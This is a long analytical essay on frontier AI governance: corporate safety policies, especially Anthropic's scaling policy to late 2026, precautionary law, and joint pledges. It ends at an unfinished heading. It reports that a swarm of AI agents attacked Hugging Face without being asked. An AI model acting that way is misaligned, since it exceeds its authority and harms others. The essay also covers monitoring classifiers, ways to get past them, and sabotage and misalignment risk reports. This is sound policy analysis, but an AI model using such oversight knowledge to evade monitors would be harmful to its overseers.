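# Corporate self-governance, state-directed acceleration and precautionary regulation of advanced AI

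## The three approaches and how to compare them

AI governance is the public and private rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the argument about it now concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability developers have reached. "General-purpose AI model" is the European Union's legal term for a model that can do many tasks and that other firms can build into many products. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, make frontier models.

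Nobody knows precisely how much harm these models could do. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war this century, but they accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability. Rule-makers therefore face the Collingridge dilemma, which an essay in Just Security, an online law journal, applies to AI. A technology is easy to control early on, when too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it, but control has become slow and expensive by the time the harms are clear.

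Companies and governments have responded in three ways:

- **Corporate self-governance** means rules on AI risk that a developer writes, applies and can change itself, alone or with other companies.
- **State-directed acceleration** means the use of state money, planning, permits, procurement or deregulation to speed up AI development or adoption for national advantage.
- **Precautionary regulation** means binding duties that legislators impose on developers before anyone has proven harm, because they judge waiting for proof too dangerous.

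### Four questions

Four questions separate the approaches, and they can be put to any particular policy.

| | Corporate self-governance | State-directed acceleration | Precautionary regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The developer's management | The national government and its planners | Legislators, then a regulator |
| What happens by default when the danger is uncertain? | Development continues until the company's own tests reach a limit it has set | Development continues, and the state tries to speed it up | Development continues only under duties that already apply |
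| Which instruments? | Published safety policies, internal testing, joint pledges | Subsidies, plans, faster permits, public purchasing, repeal of rules | Statutes, reporting duties, fines |
| Who pays if the decision is wrong? | The public if the company was too lax, its investors if it was too strict | Taxpayers for wasted investment, the public for accidents | Developers and their customers if the danger was not real, the public if the duties were too weak |

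The first answer is less clear-cut than it looks, because whoever has the formal power to decide still needs facts, and companies hold most of them. According to the Just Security essay, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2022. To learn what a frontier model can do, a regulator has to test it with the developer's cooperation or rely on what the developer says.

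Environmental law's standard answer to the last question is that the polluter should, in principle, bear the cost. That works when the polluter can afford it. A software company can compensate customers for a data breach, but no company could compensate the world for a pandemic that its model had helped someone to start. In the worst cases, therefore, the public bears the harm under all three approaches. The approaches differ mainly in who bears the harm from smaller mistakes and from excessive caution.

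### Which mistake each side fears

In AI regulation, a false positive means treating a safe model as dangerous, and a false negative means treating a dangerous model as safe. Ordinary science guards mainly against false positives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that many defenders of precaution want regulators to guard more against false negatives, because a false belief that a substance is safe can be disastrous. Asbestos is the standard example. By the time scientists had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Supporters of precautionary AI law fear the same could happen with a model that nobody can recall after its release.

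Companies that govern themselves worry about rivals. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. The policy argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others pressed on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), identifies this argument as the company's main justification for rewriting its policy in February 2026.

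The argument is coherent, but it comes from a firm that would lose money by pausing, and Anthropic writes that the situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic also concludes from the argument that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers at once, which fits poorly with self-governance.

Governments that accelerate AI development have a similar fear about other states. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page describes a race for global dominance and says the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and security benefits. The claim about standards is doubtful as it stands, because the EU has few technology giants, yet the legal scholar Anu Bradford finds that it shapes digital markets worldwide through its regulation (the "Brussels effect").

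### The precautionary principle

Precautionary regulation takes its name from a principle of environmental law. The best-known wording of that principle is in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Under Principle 15, states are to take a precautionary approach according to their capabilities. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as ..." cost-effective measures.

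In its weak form, the precautionary principle only rules out uncertainty as a reason for inaction. A government that studied a threat and found every remedy too expensive would still comply. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, regards the weak form as a truism, though a useful one against industries that demand unambiguous proof of harm before they accept any rule.

The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. Its usual source is the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which came out of a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists in Racine, Wisconsin. The statement also dropped Rio's condition that the damage be serious or irreversible. Applied to AI, the weak form lets a regulator act on incomplete evidence of danger, while the strong form requires the developer to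 show that its model is safe.

Under precautionary regulation, the proponent must show safety to some set standard, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Critics often take this to mean absolute proof, which no developer could supply. The effect of the requirement depends mostly on how high the standard is and who sets it. In aviation and medical devices, the regulator sets the maximum risk, and the manufacturer submits a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the product stays below it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests the same method for general-purpose AI, but warns that a safety case may leave out important risks.

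Between the two forms lie intermediate positions. Sunstein reproduces a scale by the law professor Richard Stewart with four steps:

1. Uncertainty does not preclude regulation.
2. Regulators add a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
3. Developers must use the best available technology unless they show that there is no appreciable risk.
4. The activity is off limits unless its proponents show the same.

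The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to the third step. It explicitly invokes the precautionary principle for "systemic" risks (those from the most advanced models) that science cannot yet fully assess. Signatories accept that they will often need state-of-the-art safety measures unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. But each company also writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The developer therefore carries the burden of proof but also writes much of the test, which an aircraft maker does not do.

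One reason to shift the burden of proof to firms is that having to demonstrate safety gives them a motive to study their products. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, the firm may prefer not to investigate. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong form of the principle partly on this ground, against Sunstein's objection that it paralyses decision-makers because every option carries some risk.

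A further dispute concerns whether this much caution is rational. Decision theorists have a rule called maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, depending on circumstances. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of eight to avoid a possible loss of one, which looks foolish. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore confines the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

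- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
- The decision-makers care little for gains above the minimum they can guarantee.
- The rejected options have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

For frontier AI, the second condition is probably the hardest to meet. People who expect AI to cure diseases or decide the balance of power care a great deal about the gains, so they can accept the rest of Gardiner's argument and still refuse to slow down.

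Druzin and colleagues go further than most advocates of precaution. They argue that the precautionary principle is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They concede that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content, so their conclusion is better read as an argument that someone could make in court than as settled law.

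### Pledges, standards and laws

A pledge is a public promise by a company. The company can rewrite it, and the usual consequence of breaking it is lost trust. A technical standard is an agreed written specification of terms, tests, processes or limits, and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A law binds companies whether they agree or not, and the state can punish those that break it.

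One approach can turn into another. For example, the UK government's *A Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* proposed starting with a voluntary code of practice and then using it as the basis for a global technical standard.

In Europe, company practice has moved towards law. Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023, as a pledge. Such documents, now known as safety frameworks, are published policies on how a company will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. In July 2025 the Code of Practice made such a framework its first commitment. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework, and must assess at least once a year whether it has kept to its own rules.

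Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory. According to a European Commission page, developers can rely on the Code's safety chapter to comply with the AI Act, though following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations outside Europe. Laws can also give standards a more formal role. In the EU, firms that follow harmonised standards are legally presumed to comply.

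An instrument's form does not determine which approach it belongs to. A law that speeds up permits for data centres, for example, is a form of acceleration. In *Governing AI With Intelligence* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Urs Gasser distinguishes between norms that constrain AI, norms that enable it (such as subsidies and "sandboxes" where firms may test products without following all the usual rules), and norms that level the playing field (such as disclosure duties).

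### Two kinds of threshold

Pledges and laws aimed at frontier models need a way to identify the models they cover. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stricter safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to apply stated safeguards, or stop, once a model reaches a stated capability.

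A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which legal duties apply. Operations are easier to count than abilities, and officials can physically inspect the hardware that performs them. But computation is only a proxy for capability. A footnote in Anthropic's policy describes a hypothetical year in which developers use three times as much computation and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective scale. A law that counts operations would capture only the threefold increase in computation.

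Capability thresholds target the danger directly but depend on tests that may not exist yet. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot specify in much detail ahead of time which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

### Countries and policies

An earlier threefold division, from Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires* (2023), sorts governments by how they regulate the digital economy. An excerpt from the book (Bradford, 2024) describes the three models. The American model is market-driven, relying on firms to innovate and having the state step in mainly for national security. China's is state-driven and uses technology to serve economic growth and the Communist Party's political control. The EU's is rights-driven and uses regulation to protect individuals, democratic institutions and a fair distribution of the gains. *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire* (Bradford)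 describes how each model spreads abroad, through American companies, Chinese infrastructure and European rules. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) applies almost the same division to AI.

Bradford's scheme covers privacy, online speech and competition as well as safety, and it sorts policies by whose interests tend to win when they conflict. Sorting policies by what happens under uncertainty gives different groupings. European privacy law clearly fits the rights-driven model, but much of it deals with familiar harms, so it need not be precautionary in the sense used here. American companies' safety frameworks have no category of their own in her scheme. The White House also does more than leave matters to the market when it issues orders to speed up data-centre permits and promote AI exports.

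National labels may also be unreliable more generally. Sunstein doubts that anyone can rank countries by how precautionary they are. For instance, Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, but less strict about mad cow disease in beef and blood donations. Bradford also cautions that each of her three jurisdictions contains elements of all three models.

Governments also combine these approaches for frontier AI. In the United States, federal policy favours acceleration, while California's SB 53, a state law on catastrophic AI risk, imposes binding duties that Anthropic addresses in compliance documents separate from its voluntary policy. China has a national AI development plan and also regulates by statute. Binding legislation made up 37.9% of the regulatory approaches that Du coded in Chinese documents from 2017 to 2024, though this count measures emphasis on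 paper, not enforcement. The EU relies on self-governance within its precautionary law, since a company that signs the Code of Practice still writes its own safety framework.

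## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023–2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, when no law required an AI developer to explain how it would handle catastrophic risk. The company has revised the policy at least seven times since. This history is a test of self-governance because it shows whether a company will write a demanding rule for itself and what it does when following that rule could become expensive.

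### The 2023 design

Anthropic wanted rules for dangers that did not exist yet. Its models in 2023 were essentially chat programs, and nobody knew what their successors would be able to do. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of if-then commitments. They worked in four steps:

1. Anthropic tested a model against capability thresholds, such as enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon.
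2. A model that crossed a threshold moved up to a higher AI Safety Level (ASL).
3. Each level had its own required safeguards, some against misuse by customers and some against theft of the model.
4. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment.

Anthropic borrowed the idea of levels from the biosafety rules of American laboratories. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on reporting by Bloomberg, explains that an ASL-2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search. An ASL-3 model could give significant help to a user with basic technical knowledge.

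Anthropic set out its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, on the page where it logs changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It planned four layers of defence against misuse: checks on who gets access, classifiers (small AI models that screen questions and answers in real time), slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for patching any new trick that got through. To save money, a cheap model could monitor everything and pass suspicious cases to a stronger one. The plans against theft included requiring several people to approve access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and planting fake weights as bait for intruders.

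The pause was mostly implied. Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. But it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it understood more, so it had promised to stop if it could not meet requirements it had not yet written.

The policy had a small test in February 2025, when members of the safety team warned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the release, although the model was about to launch and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the team decided that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision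 to delay painful, according to Infobae. The episode is decent evidence that staff could stop a launch to run tests. Because the delay was short, it is only weak evidence that the company would have accepted one of many months.

### Four hopes, two of them met

Anthropic hoped that its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that competitors would copy the idea, in what the company calls a "race to the top". It also hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence that convinced other companies and governments of the danger, and that governments would be helping to build the hardest safeguards by the time they were required, since no company could build them alone.

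The policy changed behaviour inside Anthropic. The company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025, and it says the policy led it to build better classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its publication, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have done so. Legislators in California, New York and the EU later made such documents compulsory.

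Anthropic has a good but imperfect record of following its own policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. It judged the risk minimal, which seems fair, but one of its remedies was to extend the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it also amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the only insiders the policy had explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones controlled by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Perhaps it was, but a company that applies its own rule can narrow it without outside approval.

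The thresholds did much less to persuade outsiders. Anthropic had expected to announce when a model crossed a threshold, but the test results were repeatedly unclear. Its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory to settle the matter. The results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had arrived by the time the trial ended. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty was a poor argument for asking the rest of the industry to do the same. Meanwhile, governments moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth.

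The threshold for AI research had the same problem. Version 2 of the policy required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" if a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. This document would show how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell short of the threshold, but admitted that it was getting harder and more subjective to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed it. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with a version that dropped the threshold. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its strongest models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

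### Version 3.0

The third version took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic removed the language that implied a pause, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that this was the biggest change. The new version also separated what Anthropic would do regardless of what its competitors did from what it thought the whole industry should do.

The first list commits Anthropic to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. If a model becomes capable of high-stakes sabotage, for example by interfering with how its successors are trained, Anthropic will describe the model's abilities and how the company monitors them. The industry list is much more demanding. It includes security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, and a "strong argument" that a model past certain thresholds will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic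 says it will adopt these measures if others do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a serious effort to match any competitor whose safeguards work better at a similar cost.

The new policy relies on publicity instead of the pause. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but not binding. Some are concrete, such as building an internal method for getting past Anthropic's own classifiers that works at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people who find such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target, though it both set the goal and judged the result.

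Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including models used only internally that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August resembles the safety cases used in aviation. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, including that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It also includes a review of the assessment, written by Claude, the model being assessed.

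The policy required outside review only if a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic decided that it had significantly redacted the report. "Highly capable" meant roughly that the model could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect the balance of power. In April 2026, version 3.2 also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in choosing the company's directors, request a review and approve the reviewers. This helps, although the trust is not fully independent of management. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

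Version 3.3 followed on 26 May 2026 and revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Nicholas Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, checked the policy page in November and found no entry later than the August Risk Report.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite: ambiguous tests, competitors that would not slow down with it, and security requirements it could not meet alone. For the last, it cited the research organisation RAND, which has defined security levels for model weights. RAND describes the top level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as currently impossible and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to pass, but says it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

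GovAI's analysts argue that when crossing a threshold requires a costly upgrade or a pause, a company has an incentive to conclude that its model has not crossed it. They first reacted negatively to version 3.0, mostly because it dropped the promise to pause, but came to see it more favourably after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either paused, falling behind, or used an exception to continue, which would have tempted it to understate the extra risk. The analysts thought it was most honest for Anthropic to admit that it would not pause.

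They also list the change's drawbacks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators, while a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the launch will attract much less attention. A pause would also have been a costly signal that the danger was real. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without becoming more transparent. And if the obstacle is that no company can slow down alone, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it did in early 2026.

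GovAI is probably right that the old promise was unlikely to survive a real test, but admitting that a commitment is weak doesn't strengthen it. A finding of unacceptable risk, which was supposed to stop the company under the old policy, now goes into a report.

### The research threshold in November 2026

The new arrangement faced a serious test within nine months. Version 3.0 had a single threshold for AI research, roughly the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant the pace at which models improve, not researchers' productivity. A doubling counts only if automation, rather than more staff or computers, plausibly explains a substantial part of it.

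In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. On 2 November it wrote in its prospectus that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had done so, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

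Basing the decision on forecasts is sensible in principle, because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted text of the relevant part of the August report. It calculated from the private figures that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.97, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR could not share the forecasts for future models because Anthropic had redacted them.

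Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to pursue goals on its Roadmap. These include keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Anthropic also plans more ambitious security research and more systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. It recommends tougher measures to the industry but says it cannot commit to adopting them alone.

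### Exceptions for rivals

Anthropic's commitments had exceptions from the start. A footnote in the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the exception considerably. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then also have to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. GovAI concludes that all the old commitments were conditional in principle, though many readers took the commitment to pause as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

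OpenAI wrote a similar clause into its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If a rival develops or releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are tighter than those in the second version of Anthropic's policy, which covered even a rival that was only on course to pass a threshold. But staying more protective than the rival requires little if the rival has no safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

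Before Version 3.0, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and reserved the right to weaken them if competitors did not keep up. Under Version 3.0, it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs.

### A two-company pause game

A simple game shows why companies keep writing such exceptions. Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause until their safeguards are ready or to proceed. The numbers are invented for illustration. Higher numbers are better for the company, and A's result comes first.

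| | B pauses | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A proceeds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A expects B to pause. A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by proceeding, so it proceeds. If A expects B to proceed, it gets 0 by pausing and 1 by proceeding, so it still proceeds. Proceeding is therefore what game theorists call the dominant strategy. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3 by pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and better information does not solve it, because A would do better by proceeding even if it were certain that B would pause.

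A penalty can solve this problem. In this game, proceeding is worth exactly 1 more than pausing, whatever the other company does, so an expected penalty above 1 for proceeding makes pausing the better choice. The expected penalty is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If a company has only a 5% chance of paying a fine of 10, the expected penalty is 0.5, and both companies would still proceed.

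The companies' incentives change if proceeding alone yields only 2, perhaps because customers distrust a company that proceeds while its rival pauses, and the other payoffs stay the same. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 2 by proceeding, so it prefers to pause. If B proceeds, A still prefers to proceed. Each company now wants to do whatever the other does, so each needs assurance that the other will pause, not the threat of a fine. With these numbers, A should pause if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to pause too.

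Researchers studied the risks of an AI race well before the current one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that skimp on safety to finish first, and finds that the danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them. Surprisingly, it also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Companies should therefore seek assurance by checking rivals' safeguards rather than how far ahead they are, since revealing that could do harm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out conditions under which companies might cooperate, including trust, little to gain from defecting and little to lose if others do not cooperate in return.

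Which version describes the real industry depends on how much a company gains by proceeding while others wait. The commercial stakes look high for Anthropic. Hürriyet Daily News, in *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the preceding quarter came from models less than six months old. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. Its situation therefore looks more like the first game. But the model has only two players who choose once, whereas real developers can watch and respond to one another for years. The model also leaves out the public, whose losses from an accident could far exceed any payoff in the table.

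### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down. He wrote that two things had convinced him: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without anyone asking them to. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. He called current models a "gold mine" for such research and thought an extra year or two would be well spent.

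His plan had three steps. First, frontier companies would permanently give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China. In terms of the game, evaluators provide assurance and governments could impose the penalty.

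Anthropic immediately committed to working with evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary pledges, encouraged other companies to follow. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development. When the prospectus appeared in October, Mowshowitz took it to mean that Anthropic would do nothing by itself beyond its commitment on evaluators.

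Anthropic did go a little further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced several unilateral steps. Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic says it will extend it if its safeguards are still unsatisfactory. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that the company used the time to shift staff into security and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues.

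Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help improve the next generation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the 14 days begin when training ends, and that the company can still use the model for safety research during that time if it has found the model safe for internal use. The aim is to give human researchers time to study a model before it helps improve its successor.

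These steps matter somewhat because the rewritten policy did not require them, but they are small. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and 14 days is far less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. Diario TI, in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, reports that he presents the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. A company in the first game that wanted to do some good without losing its competitive position would probably behave much like this.

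For the rest Amodei wants legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. He proposes five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
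3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model may not help to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except through safety work, and a qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators can stop the training or deployment of models that pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The fourth principle targets full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement, but would still allow AI to assist human developers. For the fifth, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power but does not say where to set the thresholds, so the law would face the same measurement problem that made Anthropic's own thresholds unworkable. He also wants federal law to be a floor that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even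 when they follow the rules. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### The replies

Some critics think the appeal for regulation is self-serving. In October 2025, well before either essay, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that firms shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. Reed Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's fears were sincere.

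Sincerity does not settle Sacks's charge, since a company can believe in a rule and still profit from it. The content of the proposals is better evidence. Rules that exempt smaller companies are poorly suited to keeping out new competitors, and a power to halt training would hurt Anthropic as much as anyone. But the company had also been circulating a draft bill in Congress. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei's November principles favor the opposite on both points. Whether Anthropic's lobbyists push for the bill or the principles will be better evidence about Sacks's charge than the essays are.

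Other critics think Anthropic is moving far too fast. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, published a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the signatories include the author Steven Pinker and co-founders of the AI companies xAI and Hugging Face, and they also demand limits on Anthropic's political influence. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute and signed the statement, said that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improvement is their competitive advantage. The claim about investors has some support. Mowshowitz found in the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan depends on AI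 improving AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

The second essay did not satisfy people who want a much longer slowdown. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls it a step in the right direction but disagrees with Amodei, mainly about how long a slowdown must last. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and try to negotiate an international deal. Only if that failed would he resume research,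 as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts they would have much effect. He argues that a company could game a compulsory risk assessment if it wanted to, and Anthropic already keeps one framework to satisfy California's law and another for its own use. He also reports that the companies have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

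## Voluntary pledges by AI companies to governments

Anthropic could not make its rivals adopt safeguards as strict as its own. One response is a joint pledge, in which several companies publicly make the same promise to a government, so each has some reason to expect the others to keep it. That expectation could be enough for companies to pause in the version of the pause game where proceeding alone earns less than pausing together, provided that each company can see what the others are doing.

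Frontier developers have made three prominent joint pledges, two to the White House (in 2023 and 2026) and one at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16 at signing | 6 |
| Main promise | Test models before release, protect them from theft, share information on risks | Publish a safety framework with limits on acceptable risk | Set up four layers of controls and audits |
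| Promise to stop | None | Yes, at limits each company sets | None |
| Publication | Reports on models' abilities and flaws | The framework itself | None |
| Deadline | None | The next summit, in February 2025 | None at signing, some added in December |

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The first seven companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments on 21 July 2023. The reporters O'Brien and Miller described the main ones at the time: security testing done partly by independent experts, ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, digital watermarks to identify AI-generated images, and public reports on flaws and risks. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed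 in July 2024.

The pledge had large gaps. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out, it covered only future models more capable than those already available. Some of the wording was also very weak. For example, the companies promised to "invest in" protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft, and a company could claim to have done this by spending any amount.

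The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at Seoul, were bolder. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists signatories from four regions, including China's Zhipu AI. Each company agreed to publish how it would measure the risks of its frontier models, and promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not sufficiently reduce those risks. Competitors made this if-then commitment together, as the pause game requires.

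But each company sets its own risk limit, and one that sets it high enough will never have to stop. The Seoul pledge also has no procedure for deciding whether a company has broken it. Anthropic signed the pledge and may have breached it by dropping its own implied pause in February 2026, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether it did.

### The Accord of September 2026

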